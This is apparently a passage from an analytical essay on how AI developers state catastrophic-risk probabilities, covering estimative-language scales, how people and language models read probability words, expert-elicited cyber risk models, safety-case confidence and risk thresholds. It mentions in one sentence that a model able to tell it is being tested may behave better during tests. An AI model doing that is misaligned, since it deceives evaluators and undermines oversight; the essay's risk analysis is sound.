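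Aviation's example therefore supports attaching a rate and a unit of exposure to each term, but it doesn't show that AI developers could estimate such small rates. The same phrase can also mean very different things in different fields. In ICD 203, "highly improbable" is an approved alternative to "very unlikely" and means 5% to 20%. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Highly improbable* defines the phrase as a failure rate of at most 1 in a billion per operating hour, which gives a less than 1 in 100,000 chance of failure over a year of continuous operation.

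### A proposal to use the IPCC's terms for AI

In August 2024, an AI safety researcher proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's terms, especially for public statements about risk. Climate scientists had used and refined such terms for about thirty years during a bitter public controversy. AI risk is becoming controversial too, and clearer language would help people who misunderstand a claim in good faith. Using another science's terms would also spare readers from learning a new set.

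The proposal itself raised the main objection, which is that AI researchers sometimes discuss probabilities far below 1%, and the IPCC has no special term for 0.1% or 0.01%. It proposed using numbers in those cases, because precision matters more when a probability is extreme. This seems right, but it means that the IPCC's words would be least useful for the risk statements that matter most. A developer that believes the chance of catastrophe is below 1% would have to give a number to tell readers how far below.

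In the discussion that followed, some readers pointed to the British yardstick, whose ranges do not overlap. Another alternative was the Kesselman list, which has non-overlapping ranges of roughly equal width. The researcher still preferred the IPCC's ranges, arguing that people discussing risk more often want to say that something is at least 66% likely than that it is between 56% and 70% likely. The argument also holds at the bottom of the scale, where a safety official often wants to know whether a probability is at most 10%. Non-overlapping ranges are better, though, for comparing one year's rating with the next.

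Another suggestion was to put the range in brackets after the term every time, as in "very unlikely (0–10%)". Readers would not have to look anything up, and anyone quoting the sentence would be more likely to include the range. The brackets would also prevent confusion between similar terms, since few people would guess that "exceptionally unlikely" has a lower upper limit than "extremely unlikely".

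With numbers beside the words, a developer could extend the scale downwards by adding ranges such as 0.1% to 1% and 0.01% to 0.1%. The words would then matter much less than the numbers, and the developer would have to show that its evidence could support the distinctions between ranges, which was the problem with Kent's first chart.

The existing scales would be more useful for judgements about what a model can do. These judgements often fall in the middle of the scale, where the standard terms distinguish them reasonably well. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" its Critical threshold. If it had written "likely (55–80%)" or "unlikely (20–45%)", readers would have known how probable it thought this was.

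### How differently people read the same words

Surveys soon confirmed that the confusion extended well beyond Kent's board. David Wark asked intelligence analysts and policy staff what common terms meant. He reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, that they generally agreed on "probable" and its close equivalents but disagreed considerably about other terms.

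In the 1970s, Scott Barclay and colleagues tested 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers read sentences that were identical except for the likelihood term, and gave the percentage they thought each one conveyed. Their answers for the same term varied widely, so their experience had not given them a common scale, though the sample was small.

Asking people to give one number for a term can hide how vague the term is to them. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues (1986) avoided this by using spinners, discs with a coloured sector whose share of the area represents a probability. Participants saw two spinners and judged which one a term such as "doubtful" described better, and by how much. Many such comparisons let the researchers draw a curve for each person and term, showing how well the term fitted each probability from 0% to 100%.

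The curves differed greatly from person to person, but each person's own judgements were consistent. This suggests that people disagree because they have different meanings in mind, not merely because they answer carelessly, so telling them to read more carefully would not make them agree.

Averages across large groups are more stable. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes a review by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz that combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that groups broadly agreed on most of them. The exception was "possible", which some people placed near 0% and others near 50%. Later studies found that people are less precise about negative terms, such as "unlikely", than about positive ones. This is a problem for safety reports, because most of their conclusions are that something is improbable.

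Agreement between group averages does not help much with a single risk report, because a regulator's official may interpret its probability words very differently from the average reader. If a company means 1% by "very unlikely" and the official takes it to mean 15%, the official will think the company's estimate is fifteen times higher than it is, even if the average reader is closer.

### Publishing a key, or putting numbers in the sentence

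A company that adopts a scale has to decide where to show its numerical ranges. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) tested the effect of placement with sentences from an IPCC report. Some participants saw only the words, some could consult the IPCC's table of meanings, and others saw the numerical range next to the term in the sentence.

People generally read the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. Having the table available did not solve the problem, but including numbers in the sentence brought people's readings closer to the intended ones. Their readings also varied with their political ideology and their beliefs about climate change, so people who disagreed about climate change could also disagree about what the report had said.

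The pull towards 50% may partly reflect the fact that the scale stops at 0% and 100%. Someone who misjudges a term meaning 1% can guess at most one percentage point too low, but up to 99 points too high. Whatever the cause, a developer that described a tiny risk as "very unlikely" would probably alarm some readers more than it meant to.

In a 2014 study, Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. They again found that people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and that putting numbers beside the words improved agreement with the official ranges and made the terms easier to tell apart. The pattern was similar across countries, so it does not seem to be specific to English.

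Researchers also used such answers to work out what range each term would need to match ordinary usage. For "very likely", the answers of 347 Americans gave a range starting at 65% by one method and 75% by another, whereas the IPCC's range starts at 90%. A scale that followed ordinary usage would therefore be easier to understand, but it would allow "very likely" to describe less probable events. The designers of the British yardstick tried to stay close to the average reader's understanding of each term, and their "highly likely" starts at 80%.

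These experiments are good evidence that a developer should put numbers in the sentence rather than rely on a glossary at the back. But they used everyday probabilities and climate findings, so they do not show how people would read "very low risk" of a catastrophe, or whether readers would treat 0.1% and 0.01% differently when shown both.

### Whether severity changes the meaning

The IPCC's guidance warns that readers may interpret a probability term differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite work by Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag, who found that people chose stronger words for a hurricane than for equally likely snow flurries. Readers seemed to expect this exaggeration and to allow for it by assuming a lower probability when the event was severe.

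A fixed scale could therefore mislead such readers. If "unlikely" means the same probability for a hurricane as for a snow flurry, people who usually discount the word for severe events will underestimate the chance of a hurricane. Readers could also underestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe if they assume that a safety report uses dramatic language because the subject is dramatic.

Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found the opposite effect. When they controlled for how common the events were, people took the same term to mean a higher probability if the outcome was severe. The results may differ because the researchers used different events or asked the question differently. Neither group tested AI catastrophes, so the direction of any bias there is uncertain. Either way, it is unsafe to assume that readers will take "very unlikely" to mean the same probability for a data breach as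 for a pandemic, even if a company defines the term once for both.

### How language models read the terms

Many people now use language models to summarise or draft documents, so how a model interprets "unlikely" can affect what people learn from a risk report. Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, on 11 expressions from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times for the number from 0 to 100 that matched each expression, and compared the answers with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz's review.

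The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For other terms, the models tended to give higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The gap seemed about two percentage points larger for negative terms such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the researchers considered this result only suggestive.

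If a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% probability and the reader takes it to mean 18%, the reader will underestimate the risk. A developer that used a model to draft its risk report could introduce this error. Stating probabilities as numbers would prevent it, provided the model did not replace them with words.

In another test, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a suitable term, and later asked the same model to turn that term back into a number. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the original by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Answering 50 every time would have missed by 25 points on average, and four of the smaller models did worse than that. Llama 3 8B, for example, missed by nearly 28.

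An error of 4.5 percentage points hardly matters if the original number was 60%, but if it was 0.1%, the answer could be dozens of times too high. The test could not properly measure errors on such small probabilities, because the models started from whole numbers and had to answer in whole numbers. The test also did not include "low" or "very low", the terms that Anthropic uses.

Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models. In some cases it also caused new mistakes. One model, asked about "almost certain", answered 1% because it estimated how often the phrase's exact wording would appear in ordinary text.

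The larger models seem to have improved. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared older models with 123 people on 17 terms and found that GPT-4 differed significantly from the people on 12. Its typical answer for "likely" was 15 points away from theirs. The two studies used different questions and human samples, so comparing them does not measure the improvement precisely.

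Both studies leave out much of what happens when a model reads a real report. Petridis and colleagues presented each term without context and used only one wording for each set of instructions. They also cite earlier research by Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher probability to the same term when it describes a claim they already consider true. This bias was much larger in models than in people. Two models with different assumptions about AI could therefore summarise the same sentence about AI risk differently.

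### What a scale cannot settle

Two developers could adopt the same scale and both call a catastrophe "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)", but one might mean 0.9% per year and the other 0.9% over ten years. The first developer's annual risk would then be about ten times the second's. They could also differ on other parts of the risk statement, such as which harm they meant and whether the estimate accounted for their safeguards.

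Besides setting a scale of probability words, the ODNI directive requires analysts to address the timing and nature of the event, and to state how a major judgement differs from the one they published before. Under that last rule, Anthropic would have had to say whether its change in wording from "not completely negligible" in October 2025 to "not negligible" in February 2026 reflected a change in its judgement.

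The British rules for the National Risk Assessment cover how broadly to define an event. Officials consider "terrorism" too broad to assess, and an attack with a particular explosive at a particular site too narrow to help with general planning. They look for a scenario between the two and publish the likelihood of its reasonable worst case. "Catastrophic misuse of AI" is about as broad as "terrorism", so a developer would need to define a narrower event before it could usefully state a likelihood in words or numbers.

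## How numerical risk estimates are made, and how far they can be trusted

A developer that has defined a narrow enough event can estimate its probability by splitting it into stages and estimating each stage's probability separately. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are expert opinions, so the result depends heavily on which experts supply them.

### From a scenario to a number

Suppose gangs try to rob a bank vault ten times a year. A gang must get past the guards, open the vault and escape, and it has a 10% chance of completing each stage if it completed the one before. Each attempt therefore has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, chance of success, and ten attempts give about a 1% chance of at least one robbery a year. If a robbery costs the bank $5 million, the expected loss is about $50,000 a year.

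Suppose a new drill raises the chance of opening the vault from 10% to 30%. The success rate per attempt triples to 0.3%, and the yearly risk rises to about 3%. The drill's marginal risk is about two percentage points.

The bank won't know these inputs exactly. If it expects 3 to 30 attempts a year, each with a 0.03% to 0.3% chance of success, the yearly risk without the drill could be from 0.09% to 8.6%. The extremes are less likely than the results in between. To see how likely each result is, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. If all values in each range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about 0.2% and 4%, with a median of 0.9% and a mean of 1.4%.

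Simulation shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the final estimate, but it can't correct a wrong input range or add a missing link between inputs. If news of the drill attracted twice as many gangs, the yearly risk would be about 6% instead of 3%. A model that treats the number of attempts as unrelated to their chance of success would leave out this increase.

### How experts supply the inputs

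In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI adapted this approach to AI. They first generated scenarios by combining kinds of attacker, target and method of attack. For cybersecurity this gave 560 scenarios, which they cut down by asking which were plausible and which had happened before. They then broke each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

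They first estimate all four quantities for attackers without help from AI, using past incidents where they can. Next they choose tests, usually benchmarks, that indicate what a model can do. They ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had a model with a given score, then combine the answers in a simulation.

Analysts must judge how finely to divide an attack into stages. Smaller stages are easier to estimate and to match to a test. But experts may imagine different ways of completing each stage, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen.

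To check their estimates for attacks without AI, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about large errors, but the check involved only one reviewer and could not show that the other nine figures were right.

The researchers collect the estimates using a form of the Delphi method. Experts answer separately, discuss their answers, then answer again. The researchers then combine the final figures without requiring agreement. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

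An earlier pilot shows how much risk estimates depend on who the experts are. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) studied a single stage of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. Seven experts looked at five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its AI model could reliably solve.

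The combined estimates were 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Discussion lowered one expert's answer for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30%. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

The experts had worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard puzzles. The second thought the model would help only a little, because real attacks are messier than puzzles. For the second-hardest puzzle, the final answers in the first group were between 55% and 60%, while both answers in the second were 33%. The starting point was 25%, so the first group expected about four times as much uplift as the second.

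More puzzles would not settle this, because the groups disagreed about what puzzle results show. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring people's success at realistic tasks with and without a model. Until someone does that, a company could get a high or a low estimate from the same test score, depending on which experts took part.

### Nine cyberattack scenarios

SaferAI's largest exercise, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the full method to nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It estimated the expected yearly damage from each. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The process was so slow that the experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, the researchers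 had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and a human specialist checked for implausible answers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher if attackers had the best models of October 2025 than if they had no AI, and higher still if they had a hypothetical model that could complete every task in the two benchmarks used. The estimates for "current" models describe a weaker generation than Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity almost a year later.

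Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, which the researchers attributed partly to Claude's answers. The estimates without AI had wide ranges that allowed for rare, very large losses, while Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges. For example, if an attack costs $1 million nine times out of ten and $100 million otherwise, the average cost is $10.9 million. An estimate with AI of $1 million to $5 million would leave out the rare case, so AI would seem to reduce the damage.

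Both the human experts and Claude estimated the ransomware scenario, so their results can be compared directly. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. When the simulation combined all the estimates, the increase in total risk due to AI was in some cases more than ten times larger with the experts' estimates than with Claude's. The scenario and method were the same, so the whole gap came from who supplied the estimates.

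The human panel had weaknesses too. Some experts gave wide ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, but others were just as confident when they were outliers. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could get round a model's safeguards and left out any improvement in the victims' defences, so their results are closer to inherent than residual risk. They warn that experts probably underestimate very rare and very large losses. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that critics could see where they disagreed, which seems the right use for the numbers at present.

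### Attempts since then

Biological weapons are harder to model than cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of records of software flaws and break-ins, whereas there is no comparable database of biological attacks. Experts on biological weapons must reason about attacks that have not occurred, which makes their training in calibration more important.

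According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a specialist workshop, suitable experts are also scarce because few people understand both AI development and the danger being assessed. Participants were keen to find out whether language models could replace these experts, but some worried that there was little evidence that the models estimate risk well.

Language models agree with each other much more than people do, which is one reason to be cautious about their estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the probabilities that 241 models gave when asked about this risk. The average was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models may have learned the same conventional figure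 from similar training data, in which case asking additional models would add little information. Their answers also rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, so a company's estimate could depend partly on which model it used.

The largest recent panel of people gave much higher figures than any developer's ratings suggest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. If those 18 risks were independent and each exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Many of the risks overlap, so the experts probably had a lower total in mind.

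The study's estimates do not directly contradict Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low". Its examples of catastrophic harm include a loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than the existential threats in Anthropic's definition, and it covers risks from the whole industry, such as inequality and environmental damage. But the experts put all 24 risks above 5% in a scenario with pragmatic precautions. A developer that thinks its own systems contribute very little to these risks could usefully explain why.

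### What a clean test record can show

Developers can replace some opinions with test results, but tests that find no failures say surprisingly little about rare events. As in the formula for combined exposure, a safeguard that fails with probability p in each independent trial has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing all n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

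(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Any higher failure rate would probably have shown itself. The bound falls slowly as the number of trials grows:

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in a million |

A run of 3,000 trials without a failure supports only the claim that the safeguard fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. If people made a million similar attempts each year after release, that bound would still allow about 1,000 successes a year.

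The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. A developer might produce 3,000 tests by writing 100 versions of each of 30 basic attacks. If the versions of each attack tend to succeed or fail together, the developer has effectively run closer to 30 trials, and the bound is closer to 10% than 0.1%.

Even a large and varied set of tests may not represent deployment. Attackers can look for whatever the testers left out, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better during the test. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also doubt that laboratory tests can show with certainty how models will behave in other settings, or when they interact with users and with each other. Running more trials does not fix this, because the formula describes only the conditions under which the developer ran them.

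A historical record with no incidents has the same limits. Thirty years without a certain kind of biological attack would put a 95% upper bound of about 10% on its yearly probability, but only if conditions had stayed the same. Capable AI models are new, so most of those years provide little evidence about the risk when such models are available.

### Putting a number on confidence in a safety case

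A developer can try to estimate how likely its safety argument is to be sound, instead of estimating the risk itself. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (February 2025), using part of a safety case for cyber misuse. The safety case was that a model could not give attackers significant help, so deploying it did not pose "unacceptable cyber risk".

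The part they studied had seven components, and the conclusion held only if all seven did. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. A full safety case has many more components. If it had 50, each would need about 99.9% confidence to support 95% confidence in the conclusion.

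Barrett and colleagues thought it would be very hard to justify such high figures, especially for claims about the future. They noted that other kinds of argument might do better, such as those with several separate lines of evidence for the same claim. Two independent arguments that are each 80% likely to be sound have a 4% chance of both being wrong. But a mistaken assumption shared by both would raise that chance.

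They still concluded that the attempt was worthwhile, because the process can improve the safety case even if the final number is not credible. Assessors have to write down their doubts about each component to give it a probability. They can then work out which doubts would matter most if correct and how much effort each would take to resolve, and start with the most important. The researchers based this conclusion on their experience with one small example, not on a comparison of safety cases written with and without numbers.

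A figure of 95% here means 95% confidence in the argument, not a 5% chance of disaster. A developer can raise its confidence by making a weaker claim. It might be 60% confident that a model poses no cyber risk, but 95% confident that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is below 1%. Two companies' confidence figures are therefore comparable only if they are about the same claim.

Some industries, such as car electronics and aircraft software, have standards that set how much assurance is enough. Frontier AI had no such standard when the researchers wrote, so each developer had to decide for itself.

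### Risk thresholds and risk tiers

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using these uncertain estimates mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points.

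In the bank example, suppose the bank will accept a 2% yearly chance of robbery. With ten attempts a year, each may have at most a 0.2% chance of success. If the other two stages each stay at 10%, the chance of opening the vault must not exceed 20%. The bank can test each new drill and strengthen the vault whenever one opens it more than 20% of the time. The 20% figure is a capability threshold. Testing whether a drill exceeds it is much easier than estimating the number of robberies.

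The capability threshold is still only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If there were actually 30 attempts a year, a drill that just met the 20% limit would bring a yearly risk of about 6%, three times what the bank meant to accept. But others could check the bank's reasoning, and once the bank learned the true number of attempts, it would know how to correct the threshold. Most developers have not published such a calculation for their capability thresholds, and may not have made one.

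Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting a risk threshold. A company that sets its threshold in advance will find it harder to persuade itself later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It can also spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers, and it can replace a safeguard with a better one as long as the risk stays below the threshold.

They also acknowledge that AI risk is extremely hard to estimate, that general-purpose systems have both harmful and beneficial uses, and that a fixed limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Someone also has to decide how much harm to accept for a given benefit, and they argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate choice. They therefore recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for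 now. The tenfold gap that SaferAI's researchers found the following year supports their caution.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to consider a common system of risk tiers, which are categories of expected harm, each with precautions fixed in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with invented figures. An 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but chances of 95% and 5% respectively might both be unacceptable.

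Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates wherever the science allows. They think cybersecurity is a good candidate because organisations already report many incidents, and because minor AI-enabled attacks will probably come before major ones. If the margin of error is too wide, they recommend that developers define the tiers by scenarios instead, with partial versions of a harmful scenario marking the lower tiers. They recommend capability thresholds only as a last resort. Loss of control may need one of these alternatives because its possible outcomes vary so much in severity.

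Tiers reduce the need for precision, because two slightly different estimates will usually fall in the same tier. They don't help much if the uncertainty is wider than the tiers. If the boundary between two tiers were 1%, the bank's simulated range of 0.2% to 4% would span both. The bank would have to choose between its median of 0.9% and its mean of 1.4%, and that choice alone would determine the precautions.

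### What stands behind nuclear safety figures

The nuclear industry also deals with accidents too rare to count. The British limit mentioned earlier is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per plant-year. By the formula for clean records, supporting that figure from experience alone would take about 30,000 plant-years without a death, or 400 plants operating for 75 years.

Engineers therefore calculate the risk, as they do in aviation. In a fault tree, they start with an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In an event tree, they start with one failure and follow what could happen next. They use Monte Carlo simulation, as SaferAI does, to carry the uncertainty through the calculation. They also use expert opinion, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has guidance on how to collect it. AI risk modellers ask experts too, but have to rely on them for far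 more of the calculation.

One reason is that AI developers train a model on data without specifying its internal workings, so they lack failure rates for its parts. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers have no complete blueprint from which to predict the model's behaviour.

Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that companies in mature fields often have to model their risks in line with international standards. In the nuclear industry, regulators also set the risk limits, and American officials consulted the public about theirs. In AI, it is not settled who should do the modelling, who should check it or how widely to share the results, and developers have not stated their own risk tolerances.

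All five fields combine probabilities with guarantees that certain events will not happen. If engineers can show that a reactor's design withstands an accident, a nuclear regulator does not have to rely entirely on an estimate that the accident is unlikely. Developers can rarely give such guarantees for an AI model, so an error in the estimated probability would matter more.

AI companies could adopt some of the nuclear industry's practices fairly soon. Regulators could set limits and require independent checks without waiting for better science, but they can't supply decades of failure data or a detailed understanding of how a model works. An AI risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 would therefore deserve much less trust than the same estimate for a reactor, even if AI companies followed the same procedures as the nuclear industry.

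### When two companies' numbers would be comparable

Two companies' estimates are comparable if a difference between them can only come from their models and safeguards. The event, period and baseline must match, as with any risk statement. The companies must also use the same figures for things neither controls, such as the number of attackers, and report the same statistic, such as the median, the mean or an upper bound. Their experts must be similar enough that swapping them would not change the result much.

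Suppose one company reports a yearly risk of 0.4%, assuming that ten groups will attempt an attack, and another reports 0.8%, assuming twenty. Their systems may be equally safe, because the difference could come entirely from the assumed number of attackers. A table showing only the two percentages would make the second system look twice as dangerous.

When two companies share assumptions, a comparison of their estimates can be more reliable than either estimate alone. If both assumed ten groups and there are really fifty, both estimates are about five times too low, but the second company's risk is still about twice the first's. Caputo and colleagues suggest that bodies such as government AI institutes supply information about the wider risk landscape, which would help companies share assumptions. Shared assumptions would still not make it safe to check the estimates against a fixed limit.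 With the same fivefold error, an estimate of 0.8% would pass a limit of 1% although the true risk was about 4%.

The same reasoning applies to ranges, so readers need to know where the uncertainty comes from as well as how wide it is. Suppose one company reports a risk of 0.1% to 1% and the other 0.2% to 2%. If all the uncertainty is about the number of attackers, which is the same for both, the second company's risk is about twice the first's whatever that number is, even though the ranges overlap heavily. If the ranges instead come from separate panels making separate judgements, they are weak evidence of which risk is higher.

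Two companies could test the teams that estimate risk for them by having both teams assess the same reference system. If one team put the system's risk at 0.2% and the other at 2%, the tenfold gap could only come from the teams, and readers would know to expect a similar gap between the figures the two companies publish about their own models.

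## What precise wording gains and what it costs

Two companies with comparable estimates would still have to decide how precise to be when stating them publicly. "0.2% a year" gives readers more to check than "very low", but the company may not know enough to justify that precision.

### The case for numbers

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer of MIRI, a Californian institute that studies catastrophic risk from AI, examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They found that none of the frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept, or how it would assign a probability to any risk. They challenged developers who consider the catastrophic risk acceptable "to quantify those beliefs where others can see and critique them".

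They want each developer to publish and explain estimates of the total risk it is causing, the reliability of its safeguards, how often its tests give false alarms or miss a danger, and the residual risk it will accept. The framework need not contain these figures, which would change often, but it should describe how the developer produces them.

Separate estimates can show that several small doubts add up to a large one. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and there is a 5% chance that the developer never thought to test for it, a 5% chance that a test would miss it, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail. The chance that at least one of these happens is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 19%. A developer that only called each step "reliable" might not notice that the combined chance of failure is this high.

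Stating risks as numbers also makes it harder to justify leaving out a risk on the grounds that it is poorly understood. In 2025, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it believed the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Collman and colleagues replied that a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would justify the omission, but poor understanding does not.

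Outsiders can test a definite claim more easily than a vague one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites British government advice that thresholds should be specific enough for "multiple observers with access to the same information" to agree on whether a model has met them. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wants standards bodies to agree on a list of the smaller abilities that make up each dangerous capability. Companies could then make comparable claims about capability without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

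Definite wording also makes it easier to see when a company drops a commitment. Anthropic originally promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training. Collman and colleagues noticed that this promise was missing from the March 2025 version of the policy. If Anthropic had promised only to "prepare appropriately", it could have stopped preparing without changing the policy's text.

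Readers can add up numerical limits from different companies, but not ratings such as "very low". If five developers each put their yearly risk of contributing to a catastrophe at no more than 0.5%, and all are right, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is at most 2.5%. This is true whether or not the risks are independent, because overlap only lowers the total.

Using numbers can also help people find the source of a disagreement. Suppose a company puts a yearly risk at 0.01% and a critic puts it at 1%. Both think there is a 50% chance that someone attempts an attack, and a 10% chance that it succeeds if the safeguards fail. So the company must think the safeguards fail 0.2% of the time, and the critic 20%. Testing the safeguards could settle much of the argument. If one had said "low" and the other "unacceptable", they might not have known whether they disagreed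 about the facts.

Collman and colleagues anticipate the objection that critics would call the numbers wrong, and reply that inviting such criticism is part of the purpose. They have a stake in the result, since they expect honest estimates to show that continued development is reckless. But someone who expects low estimates has just as much reason to want them published.

### The case for flexibility

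Developers can object that giving a number implies knowledge nobody has. Even the speed of a company's own research is hard to measure, and it is much easier to observe than the chance of a catastrophe. According to Scripps News, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in November 2026, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." Later that month, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

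Collman and colleagues answer that when a risk is poorly understood, the assessment should report high uncertainty. A company might be able to say only that a risk is between 0.01% and 10%. That is a poor estimate, but a regulator would learn from it that the company cannot rule out a 10% risk. The phrase "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" would not have made that clear. People may still quote only the middle of the range. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid single figures, but a weaker reason to avoid ranges.

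Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on his blog thezvi, that Anthropic stopped checking whether its models could act autonomously because they plainly could. It also dropped checkpoints based on growth in effective computing power. A company that had kept its 2023 thresholds would now learn nothing from testing against them.

This is a good reason to revise capability thresholds, if the company records what it changed. It is a weaker reason to revise a risk tolerance, because the amount of harm society will accept need not change whenever models improve. Britain, for example, can keep its limit of 1 in 10,000 per nuclear plant-year when reactor designs change.

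Exact statements can also expose a company to lawsuits, since a court can compare a published number with internal emails. Mowshowitz wonders whether, to avoid breaking new state laws, Anthropic describes some of its plans as goals instead of commitments. But legal pressure can make a company more candid. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its planned share sale, warning that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. Zinner (2026) compared versions of the prospectus in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and found that, a week later, Anthropic added that this had already happened. Anthropic may have made the admission there because American companies can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus.

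Another objection is that a published limit gives staff a target to stay under. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards if a yearly risk exceeds 1%, and five defensible methods give estimates of 0.6%, 0.9%, 1.2%, 1.5% and 2%. Anyone who wants to release the model has a reason to prefer the first two methods. The company could prevent this by choosing its method before it sees the results, or by letting an outsider choose. A vague limit would not solve the problem, because the company could call any of the five results "acceptable" and nobody outside could show that it had changed its standard.

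### Anthropic's rewrite of its policy

Anthropic made its policy more flexible in February 2026 with version 3.0. The previous system matched capability thresholds to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. If a model needed protections that Anthropic could not provide, the company had to pause development until it could.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic replaced this system with a requirement for a "strong argument" for safety, and no longer sets a test that a model must pass before release. Its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models now applies only when it is ahead of its competitors.

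In exchange, Anthropic took on more reporting. Besides the regular risk reports, it must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It describes these plans as public goals, not commitments. When it releases a new model, it must explain what has changed since the last risk report. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to do this after realising an update is needed. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

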